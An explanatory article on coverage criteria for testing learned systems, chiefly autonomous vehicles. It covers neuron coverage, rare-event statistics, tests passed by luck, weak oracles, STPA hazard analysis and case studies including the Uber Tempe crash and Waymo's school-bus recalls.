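# Coverage criteria for testing learned systems against safety-critical states

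## What it means to cover a learned system with tests

Coverage criteria are rules for measuring how much of a defined list a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers first developed them for programs written by hand, where the list might contain every line of code, and aviation authorities still rely on them for flight software. A learned system, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or an agent built on a language model, gets at least some of its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. It can run all of its code and pass a very large number of tests without being tested in the situations where an error would do serious harm, so its testers need a different kind of list.

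Regulators now have to judge such tests. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations include a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The parts of a test

In an invented example, a small delivery vehicle drives itself through residential streets and must stop for people from speeds of up to 30 km/h. A neural network finds people in the camera images, and hand-written code controls the brakes.

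The functional specification states in writing what the system must do, what it must not do, and under what conditions. For the delivery vehicle, one line might read: "At any speed up to 30 km/h, the vehicle shall stop at least one metre short of a person in its path." The conditions make up the operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft UN regulation requires a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. The delivery vehicle's domain might include rain and unlit streets but exclude snow.

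A state is the situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the people around it, how wet the road is, and how much light there is. A state is safety-critical if a wrong response can cause serious harm that a right response would avoid. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. Its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 4.2 metres before braking and 6.9 metres while braking, about 11 metres in all. If a person steps out 13 metres ahead, the state is safety-critical because the vehicle can stop in time only if it reacts almost at once. If the person is 60 metres ahead, the network could miss them for more than five seconds and the vehicle could still stop. At 3 metres, braking cannot prevent the collision because the vehicle reaches the person before the brakes act.

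The international testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. In simulation, the preconditions and inputs are often just a starting state. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) specify the positions, speeds and routes of the vehicles, run the simulator from there, and examine the resulting sequence of states. They accept a starting state only if there is at least one safe way to drive from it, which would rule out the person at 3 metres.

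The test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether the system passed. For the delivery vehicle, a program can do this by measuring the final gap between the vehicle and the person. The test suite is all the test cases together with the rule for judging each result.

### Coverage as a fraction

Speed and distance vary continuously, so the delivery vehicle has no finite set of possible tests. Even for ordinary software, ISO/IEC/IEEE calls exhaustive testing impossible in nearly all non-trivial cases. Testers therefore write down a finite list of things to exercise, called coverage items, and count:

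coverage = coverage items exercised ÷ coverage items listed

What a coverage figure means depends on its denominator, although the numerator gets most of the attention. Suppose the team describes each encounter with a person by three factors. The vehicle's speed is 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 km/h. The person is standing in the lane, crossing from the left, crossing from the right, walking ahead of the vehicle, or stepping out from behind a parked van. Conditions are dry day, wet day, dry night or wet night. The team then runs five tests.

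| Test | Speed | Person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 km/h | standing in the lane | dry day |
| 2 | 15 km/h | crossing from the left | wet day |
| 3 | 20 km/h | crossing from the right | dry night |
| 4 | 25 km/h | walking ahead | wet night |
| 5 | 30 km/h | stepping out from behind a van | dry day |

If the list contains the individual values, it has 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 items, the five tests exercise all of them, and coverage is 100%. If it contains the combinations, it has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 items, and the same five tests cover 5%. The 95 untested combinations include a person stepping out from behind a van on a wet night with the vehicle at full speed, which is probably the hardest case. If the list has a single item, the requirement to stop for people, any one of the five tests gives 100% coverage.

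Official definitions leave the same room for choice. AKIT's *test coverage (1)*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, gives two. In one, coverage is the extent to which the test cases test the system's requirements. In the other, it is the percentage of "specified test coverage items" exercised, so whoever specifies the items decides what 100% means. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several criteria for neural networks whose domains have no defined upper limit, so they yield a count rather than a percentage. Testers can use the count to compare two suites, but not to tell how much remains untested.

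### Coverage, pass rate and adequacy

Coverage measures what the tests tried, while the pass rate measures how often the system responded correctly. In Li and colleagues' formal account of a test method, a coverage function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the set of test cases alone, and a separate score function takes the test cases together with the system's responses. A test therefore covers its item whether the vehicle passes or fails. Ten thousand successful stops on dry days at 10 km/h give a pass rate of 100% but coverage of at most 5% on the list of combinations above.

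A pass rate also depends on the mix of test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's true accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers fully covered a list of two items, cats and dogs, but their results differ by eight percentage points. Li and colleagues require a sound test method to produce roughly equal scores for two suites with equal coverage. The cat-and-dog list fails that requirement, and many lists used in practice would too.

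A further question is whether the suite is adequate, meaning good enough to support the decision that rests on it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes adequacy criteria as metrics for determining whether a suite is thorough enough for a given objective. The criteria can be based on the code, the specification, or faults that testers plant to see whether the suite detects them. But someone still has to choose the metric and set the threshold. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) quote an older remark on how much testing is enough, "'Enough' implies judgement," in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide from NASA, Boeing and the US aviation regulator.

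Even with full coverage, a finite set of passed tests cannot prove that a system will behave correctly in every situation. Low coverage is often the more useful result, because each empty cell in the list of combinations shows testers a test they still need to write. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) notes that coverage metrics do not guarantee the absence of faults but do give testers feedback for improving a suite.

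### Code coverage in ordinary software

In hand-written software, the usual coverage items are parts of the program. Statement coverage, the simplest criterion according to NIST's *Statement coverage* entry, is the percentage of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so the tests must make every "if" come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

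Suppose the delivery vehicle's braking code contains the line "if A or B, then brake", where A means the camera network reports a person and B means the radar reports an obstacle. For each criterion, the table gives a set of tests that satisfies it and a programming mistake those tests would not catch. T stands for true and F for false.

| Criterion | Tests (A, B) | A mistake that survives |
|---|---|---|
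| Statement coverage | TT | "A and B": brakes only if both sensors agree |
| Branch coverage | TF, FF | "A" alone: ignores the radar |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | "A or B, but not both": fails to brake when both sensors report |
| Every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | none in this decision |

Testing every combination of conditions is safest, but a decision with n independent conditions needs 2ⁿ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logic in five airborne systems, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC generally needs n + 1 tests, or 37 for this example. A variant called masking MC/DC needs only 2√n tests, rounded up, or 12, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025), which describes how that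 widely used compiler gained support for MC/DC in 2024.

In aviation, the required coverage criterion depends on how critical the software is. The software standard DO-178B required statement coverage for levels A to C, branch coverage (called decision coverage there) for levels A and B, and MC/DC only for level A, the most critical. Developers still use MC/DC to meet the successor standard, DO-178C, as *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025) notes.

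Engineers following these standards derive tests from the requirements, run them, compare the behaviour with the requirements, and only then check which code never ran. Unexecuted code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody intended. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, say this combination gives confidence that the requirements describe what the software does and does not do, but add that 100% coverage of both requirements and code does not guarantee error-free code. The method works because programmers write the program's distinctions into its structure. If the software treats a rare input differently, it has a line or branch for that input, and an engineer can see if no test has reached it.

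### Why code coverage fails for a trained network

A trained network has no such line. Its code multiplies the input by numbers learned in training, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this for each layer. Nearly everything that separates a good network from a dangerous one is in the weights. The same code runs whether the input shows a clear view of a pedestrian or an ambiguous shadow.

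*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared line coverage with neuron coverage, a measure it introduced, on fifteen networks. There were three networks for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious software in PDF files and in Android apps. For every network, ten inputs picked at random from its test set were enough to run 100% of the lines of Python code, and for most of the systems a single random input was enough. The same ten inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of each network's neurons, and between 2.5% and 3.9% in the three steering networks. The experiment shows that line coverage reaches its maximum almost at once and so cannot distinguish a tiny test suite from a thorough one, though it does not establish that neurons are the right thing to count.

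In one example from the same paper, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image, but turned right and into the guardrail when Pei and colleagues made the image slightly darker. The network executes the same statements on both images, so a test suite with only the brighter image would have had the same line coverage as a suite with both.

Pei and colleagues tested line coverage only, but the stricter criteria should be little better. Many networks contain one kind of decision, repeated at every neuron, which passes on the incoming sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. An ordinary image will produce both outcomes somewhere among thousands of neurons, which completes branch coverage of that decision. Since the decision has a single condition, the same image also completes MC/DC.

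Cofer (2023), in slides on aviation assurance, notes that full structural coverage is too easy to reach for a neural network and cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Engineers also cannot trace a layer, a weight or a line of the code back to a particular requirement, as they can in conventional flight software. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, still finds no meaningful equivalent of the classical criteria for measuring how much of a learned system's relevant behaviour the tests have explored. Code coverage is still useful for the hand-written parts. The delivery vehicle's braking line still needs its three MC/DC tests, but they check only what happens after the camera network has reported a person and cannot show whether the network will report one.

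### Broad testing and specification-based validation

If testers cannot get a useful list of what to test from the code, they have to base it on the situations in which the system will operate. They do this in two main ways.

Broad testing estimates how often a system fails in the conditions it is likely to meet. It relies on many varied cases, drawn from long drives, random simulation or large benchmarks rather than derived from a specification. For the delivery vehicle, a team might simulate 100,000 kilometres of ordinary delivery rounds, count the encounters with people, and report the share in which the vehicle failed to stop. That share will hold on real streets only if the simulated situations occur in the same proportions as they do in use. The team does not need to know in advance what could go wrong, and it may find failures that nobody thought to list.

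In specification-based validation, testers derive every case from a requirement or a hazard in the functional specification and record the link. They check whether the system does what it must in each situation that the specification identifies as important. The team would break the requirement to stop for people into situations, such as the hundred combinations above, and run at least one test for each. This produces a coverage figure with a known denominator and a verdict for every item. The usefulness of these results depends on whether the list contains the situations that matter. ISO/IEC/IEEE uses the similar term "specification-based testing" for all testing that works from a system's inputs and outputs rather than its code, including random testing. Specification-based validation is narrower because every case must trace back to a requirement or a hazard.

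Broad testing and specification-based validation can share a simulator, an oracle and even individual test cases, but they differ in why each case is included. In broad testing, a person stepping out from behind a van on a wet night appears about as often as on real delivery rounds, which may mean not once in 100,000 kilometres. Specification-based validation includes that situation only if someone wrote it down; otherwise, the coverage figure can reach 100% without it. Which approach finds more faults has to be determined by experiment.

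## How large test campaigns miss dangerous situations

A campaign of 100,000 trips can leave a dangerous situation untested for several reasons. The situation may be too rare to occur, or may occur only in forms that even an unsafe system gets through. The training data, the test data and the simulator may all lack it. The system may respond wrongly without any check detecting the error. Some situations arise only in a whole fleet or after weeks of continuous running. Running more trips reliably solves only the problem of rarity, and is often expensive.

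### Rare situations

Suppose a situation occurs on a fraction p of trips, and a team runs n trips picked at random. Each trip misses the situation with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a dangerous situation occurs on one trip in 100,000 and the team runs 100,000 trips, the team will meet it once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it will never meet it. An operating domain is likely to contain many situations this rare. The table shows the results for twenty of them.

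| Trips | Chance of missing a given situation | Expected number missed out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 18 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 7 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 |

If the twenty situations occur independently, a campaign of 100,000 trips has only about one chance in 10,000 of meeting them all.

A rare situation can be a combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van on one delivery trip in 200, one trip in 20 takes place on a wet night, and the vehicle is at full speed in one such encounter in 25. If these are independent, all three coincide on one trip in 200 × 20 × 25 = 100,000. A campaign of 100,000 trips would include about 500 people stepping out from behind vans and about 5,000 trips on wet nights. The team could report plenty of experience with both, but there would still be a 37% chance that no trip had combined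 all three conditions.

A test campaign may meet a dangerous combination of conditions once and still not reveal the failure it can cause. If the combination occurs once in 100,000 trips and the vehicle fails in one such encounter in ten, a failure occurs once in a million trips, and a campaign of 100,000 trips has less than a 10% chance of producing one. In service, a fleet of 500 vehicles making 40 trips a day each would meet the combination about every five days and fail about every fifty days.

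The formula assumes that each trip is an independent draw, which makes most real campaigns look more thorough than they are. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that fills a simulated road with copies of the driving software under test. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that didn't affect how the vehicle should drive. If the scenarios without accidents were as repetitive, the campaign explored far fewer situations than its size suggests.

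In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued two recalls that each involved an uncommon hazard on a fast road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. A recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that may enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. A test campaign could miss either situation because it is rare, but other mechanisms could explain both cases equally well.

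### Tests passed by luck

A situation can turn up thousands of times and still test very little. Li and colleagues give the example of a car joining a main road while another vehicle approaches on it. The car starts at distance xₑ from the merge point and holds its speed vₑ. The other vehicle starts at distance xₐ and holds its speed vₐ. They can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time. The car is in this critical zone from time (xₑ − d)/vₑ to time (xₑ + d)/vₑ, and the same expression with xₐ and vₐ gives the interval for the other vehicle. The two intervals overlap only if

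|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

At equal speeds, this reduces to |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. With a critical zone that extends 5 metres on either side of the merge point, the vehicles can collide only if their starting distances differ by at most 10 metres.

Now suppose a simulator picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres. The possible pairs form a 100 by 100 square. The pairs whose distances differ by more than 10 metres fill two triangles in opposite corners, with a combined area of 90 × 90, or 81% of the square. A driving system that could not detect the other vehicle at all would therefore pass at least 81% of the tests. If the simulator picked distances up to 500 metres, the same system would pass at least 96%.

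Tests that a system passes only because no reaction was needed also hide partial faults. If a system fails to react to one merging vehicle in ten, and about 190 of 1,000 merging tests contain a conflict, it fails about 19 tests. Its pass rate is 98% overall but 90% in the tests that required a reaction.

The same thing happens when people cross in front of the delivery vehicle. At 30 km/h, a vehicle 3 metres long takes 0.36 seconds to pass a given point. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.43 seconds to cross a path 2 metres wide. They collide only if the person steps into the path less than 1.43 seconds before the vehicle arrives or less than 0.36 seconds after, a window of 1.79 seconds. If the simulator picks the person's timing at random from a 20-second period that includes this window, the vehicle would pass 91% of the tests even if it detected no one. Those tests still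 count towards coverage of "crossing from the left".

Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the vehicle can satisfy the tested properties without changing its initial speed. They want test cases that a vehicle holding its initial speed will fail. A team can apply this rule to an existing suite of simulated tests by replaying each one with a dummy driver that holds its initial speed. Any test the dummy passes provides no evidence that the real system reacts to people or vehicles.

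Li and colleagues think industry figures for incidents per distance travelled may be superficial, because a car can follow another along a highway for a very long way using one simple rule for keeping its distance. They would rather count the conflicts a vehicle meets and record how each one ends. The vehicle must also be trying to reach a destination, since a system that never moves will satisfy most safety checks.

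### Shared blind spots

If a situation cannot occur in the test environment, its probability p in each test is zero, and the chance of missing it in n tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 however large n is. This is most likely when the training data, the test data and the simulator have a common origin. Suppose the delivery team records streets only between April and September, trains the network on four-fifths of the images and tests it on the rest. The network might find 99% of the people in the test images, but that figure would not show whether it can find people in thick hooded coats. If the team then models its simulated pedestrians on the same recordings, the training, test and simulation results will seem to confirm each other even though all three omit people in such coats.

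Simulated maps can have similar gaps. According to Li and colleagues, the ten built-in maps in Carla, an open driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts. Random routes will seldom reach either one, and adding more routes will not test a roundabout with a different layout.

A designer can also leave a situation out of the system itself. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 107 metres away. At the system's maximum permitted braking,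 a car at that speed stops in about 28 metres once the brakes are fully on, so the system could easily have stopped the car in time.

| Seconds before impact | The system's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
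| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It never labelled the pedestrian as a pedestrian. The correct label would have helped only in part, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept the label "pedestrian". The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

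Uber's software design did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks, although the test cars' encounters with them were not rare. The cars had driven the route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. NTSB describes the human operators' encounters with such people as routine in one passage and occasional in another, and either word implies many encounters over 50,000 runs. Uber even trained its operators for them on a closed course with motorised dummies. The problem was not apparent from the collision log. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a person.

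The Tempe crash is good evidence of a blind spot in the design, but weaker evidence about the tests. The investigation did not establish how the system had behaved in those earlier encounters. Operators may have taken over, or people may have cleared the road before the car arrived, so the system may have passed by luck. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

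The situation could be reproduced in simulation. After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with a revised version of its software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

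### Errors that no check detects

Sometimes the situation occurs in a test and the system responds wrongly, but the test still passes because the oracle does not check for that error. If the delivery vehicle's oracle checks only for contact, and not for the required one-metre gap, a stop ten centimetres away passes. Running more tests with the same oracle will not reveal the error.

Li and colleagues find that most methods for testing driving systems either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light. To check which vehicle has priority at a junction, a test oracle needs information about what the lanes and signs on the map mean and what each vehicle is doing. Simulators such as Carla often do not provide that information through their programming interfaces, so testers have to add it themselves.

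Breaking a traffic rule can be dangerous without causing a collision. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car initially stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along its other side. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed this manoeuvre, as would one that ended the test after checking that the car stopped for the bus. To catch the error, an oracle would have to check that the car stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arm.

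Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

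Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Those miles could not have revealed that the cars would illegally pass school buses, because the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo's overall safety statistics did not measure this behaviour either. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure can be correct while the cars are illegally passing school buses, because a car can do so many times without hitting a child.

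Testing may also have missed the violations because they were rare. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 14 million over the seven weeks in which the citations occurred. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If violations were no more common than citations, a 100,000-mile test drive with the new release would have had a 92% chance of encountering none. They were probably more common, since police do not see every violation. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, referred to a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 incidents in that city alone.

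It is still unclear whether the main problem was a missing check, a missing test case or too few miles. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed. That December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and what tests and simulations the company had run (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The answers would make it much easier to tell which problem was the main one.

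Waymo deployed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, after validation it reported as successful. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that NHTSA was examining whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. The validation therefore missed something, but NHTSA has not yet determined whether the original fault persisted or the later incidents had other causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

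### States that a single short test cannot produce

At least one of the later incidents involved a remote assistant as well as the car's software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an encounter in Austin on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but a simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly could not have produced this sequence, so the system under test has to include the assistants.

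When vehicles share a group of assistants, the state also includes the number of vehicles asking for help at the same time. Suppose the delivery company has ten assistants, each of whom takes one minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, its 500 vehicles send about 100 requests an hour, and the assistants can handle 600. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and 300 vehicles ask for help within ten minutes. The assistants answer 100 of them in that time, and the other 200 vehicles wait. The last vehicle to ask waits about 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. If the team tests one vehicle at a time at a dark traffic light, even ten thousand tests would all pass, because every request gets an answer within a minute.

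On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said publicly that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests had created a backlog and delayed the replies. On this account, individual cars could usually handle a dark signal, and the trouble came from many of them needing help at once. The explanation is the company's, not an investigator's, and it is unclear from it how much of the delay came from the backlog and how much from the stationary traffic already filling the city.

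Long operation can also produce hidden states in a single vehicle. A 32-bit millisecond counter returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the delivery vehicle's software uses that counter to judge how old a camera image is, it may treat a stale image as new after the reset. A campaign of 100,000 ten-minute trips adds up to 694 days of driving, but the counter never gets past ten minutes if the team restarts the software before each trip. The team can reach the fault only by leaving the software running for seven weeks or by starting a test with the counter close to its limit.

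## Writing the specification and listing the safety-critical states

To test the situations that a long test campaign misses, a team first has to write them down. The work has five steps: state the function and the operating domain, analyse the hazards, turn each hazard into a condition that a program can check, list the states in which that condition could be violated, and trace each state to a test. Teams usually repeat the steps, since a hazard found late can change the operating domain.

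### The function and the operating domain

The delivery team first states the function in one sentence: the vehicle carries parcels through residential streets without a driver, at up to 30 km/h, and stops for people in its path. The team then describes the operating domain in measurable terms. For example, "rain" might become "rainfall of up to 10 millimetres an hour". Without a figure, two testers could disagree about whether to include a thunderstorm in the test suite.

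ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, distinguishes the domain a system is designed for from the world in which it drives. The two will nearly always differ, so the domain needs clear boundaries at which the vehicle can fall back to a safe manoeuvre. If the specification excludes snow, the vehicle must still notice when snow starts to fall during a delivery and stop somewhere safe, and the team needs tests on both sides of that boundary.

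ASAM also distinguishes a domain from a scenario, which adds the road users' behaviour. For example, a residential street with parked vans and pedestrians is part of the domain, while a person stepping out from behind one of the vans, 14 metres ahead of the vehicle, is a scenario.

### Analysing the hazards

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how the commands within a system could lead to harm. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control rather than chains of component failures. That view suits learned systems, which can cause harm even when no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps.

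**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For the delivery vehicle, these might be injury to a person (L-1) and damage to property (L-2). They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- H-1: the vehicle comes within one metre of a person while moving (L-1).
- H-2: the vehicle brakes hard for no reason in traffic (L-1, L-2).

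"The camera network misses a person" is only one possible cause of H-1, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who start from causes can easily overlook some, such as worn brakes. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, so H-1 becomes "the vehicle must stay at least one metre from people while moving".

Next, analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. In the delivery vehicle, a remote assistant instructs the driving software, the software commands the brakes, and the camera network and wheel sensors send information back to the software. Each controller acts on a picture of the world, such as "the path is clear", which may be wrong. The drawing alone can reveal problems. For example, if the software receives no signal about how wet the road is, it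 cannot allow for a longer stopping distance.

Analysts then identify **unsafe control actions** by working out when each command would be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways this can happen, shown here for the command to brake.

| The command is unsafe because the software | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| does not give it | no braking when a person is in the path | H-1 |
| gives it | hard braking on a clear road with a car close behind | H-2 |
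| gives it too early, too late or out of order | braking half a second after a person steps out 14 metres ahead | H-1 |
| stops it too soon or applies it too long | releasing the brakes while the person is still in front | H-1 |

Each example includes a context because braking is unsafe only in some contexts. The context later becomes part of a test. An analysis that included the last row would have led testers to the error in Atlanta, where a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Analysts keep a row even if the system has a safeguard against it, such as a backup radar, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard also fails.

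Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe command might occur or why a safe command might not work. The software might fail to brake because the network misses a person in a hooded coat, because the software discards the person's earlier positions when their label changes, or because a remote assistant wrongly reports a clear path. It might also brake correctly on a road too slippery for the brakes to work as expected. This step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for it, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

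### Turning a hazard into a checkable condition

No vehicle can satisfy the constraint from H-1 as it stands, since a person can step out three metres ahead. The team has to state when stopping is possible. For a vehicle at speed v that travels for a time t before its brakes act and then slows at a rate a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 30 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the delivery vehicle needs 11.1 metres to stop on a dry road, where it brakes at 5 m/s², and 15.7 metres on a wet road, where it brakes at 3 m/s². These distances assume that the network finds the person in the first image. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 0.8 metres.

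With the required one-metre gap added, the vehicle needs at least 12.1 metres to comply on a dry road and 16.7 metres on a wet one. A person who appears at exactly that distance creates a critical configuration, a starting situation that the system can only just handle safely. The team also has to decide where the critical cases end. Here it counts a case as easy if the vehicle would still comply even if the network detected the person a full second late.

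| Case at 30 km/h | Person appears, dry road | Person appears, wet road | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable by braking | under 11.1 m | under 15.7 m | how far the vehicle reduces its impact speed |
| Critical | 12.1 to 20.4 m | 16.7 to 25.1 m | whether the vehicle reacts in time |
| Easy | over 20.4 m | over 25.1 m | whether the network misses the person for more than a second |

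In the metre between the unavoidable and critical cases, the vehicle can avoid contact but cannot keep the required gap. The unavoidable cases still need their own requirement that the vehicle brake as hard as possible. If a person appears nine metres ahead on a dry road, full braking cuts the impact speed from 30 to about 17 km/h.

A person 14 metres ahead is a critical case on a dry road and an unavoidable one on a wet road, so a single distance limit would be wrong for one of them. Limits on sensor quality can have the same problem. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving model with noise added to its sensor input and found that a single noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios.

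Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on what the vehicle did earlier. Suppose a parked van hides a person until the vehicle is ten metres away. At 30 km/h, the vehicle cannot stop in time on a dry or wet road. It could have kept the one-metre gap by approaching the van at 26 km/h on a dry road or 22 km/h on a wet one. The team therefore needs a second requirement that limits the vehicle's speed near places that could hide a person. Tests for this requirement must start before the van comes into range.

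In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a similar hypothetical case. They trace the hazardous behaviour, following the lane too fast to brake in time, to a specification that does not mention hidden areas. The cause has nothing to do with machine learning, so a hand-written system built to the same specification would have the same fault.

The first requirement, R-1, now reads:

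*If a person enters the vehicle's path at least one metre beyond its stopping distance, then until that person has left the path, the vehicle shall be either stationary or at least one metre away.*

To let a program check R-1, the team can write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

G [ (enters ∧ g ≥ s + 1) → ( (v = 0 ∨ g ≥ 1) W clear ) ]

Here g is the gap to the person in metres, s is the stopping distance at the current speed on the current surface, and v is the vehicle's speed. "Enters" is true at the moment the person enters the path, and "clear" is true once the person has left it. The symbols ∧, ∨ and → mean "and", "or" and "if … then". G means "at every moment", and W means that the condition before it must hold until the one after it becomes true, or indefinitely if that never happens. A program can evaluate the formula on the log of a simulated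 trip, once for each person.

The formula needs both "v = 0" and W. Without "v = 0", the vehicle would fail whenever a person walked up to it after it had stopped. Without W, it could stop correctly, drive on while the person was still there, and pass. The formula also assumes that people do not walk towards the vehicle as it brakes. On a dry road, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second would use up about three metres of the gap, so the team must either lengthen the distance or state the assumption.

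The program can report a margin as well as a verdict. If the minimum allowed distance is 1 metre and the moving vehicle never comes closer than 1.3 metres, the verdict is a pass and the margin is 0.3 metres. Testers can then vary the situation in ways that shrink the margin.

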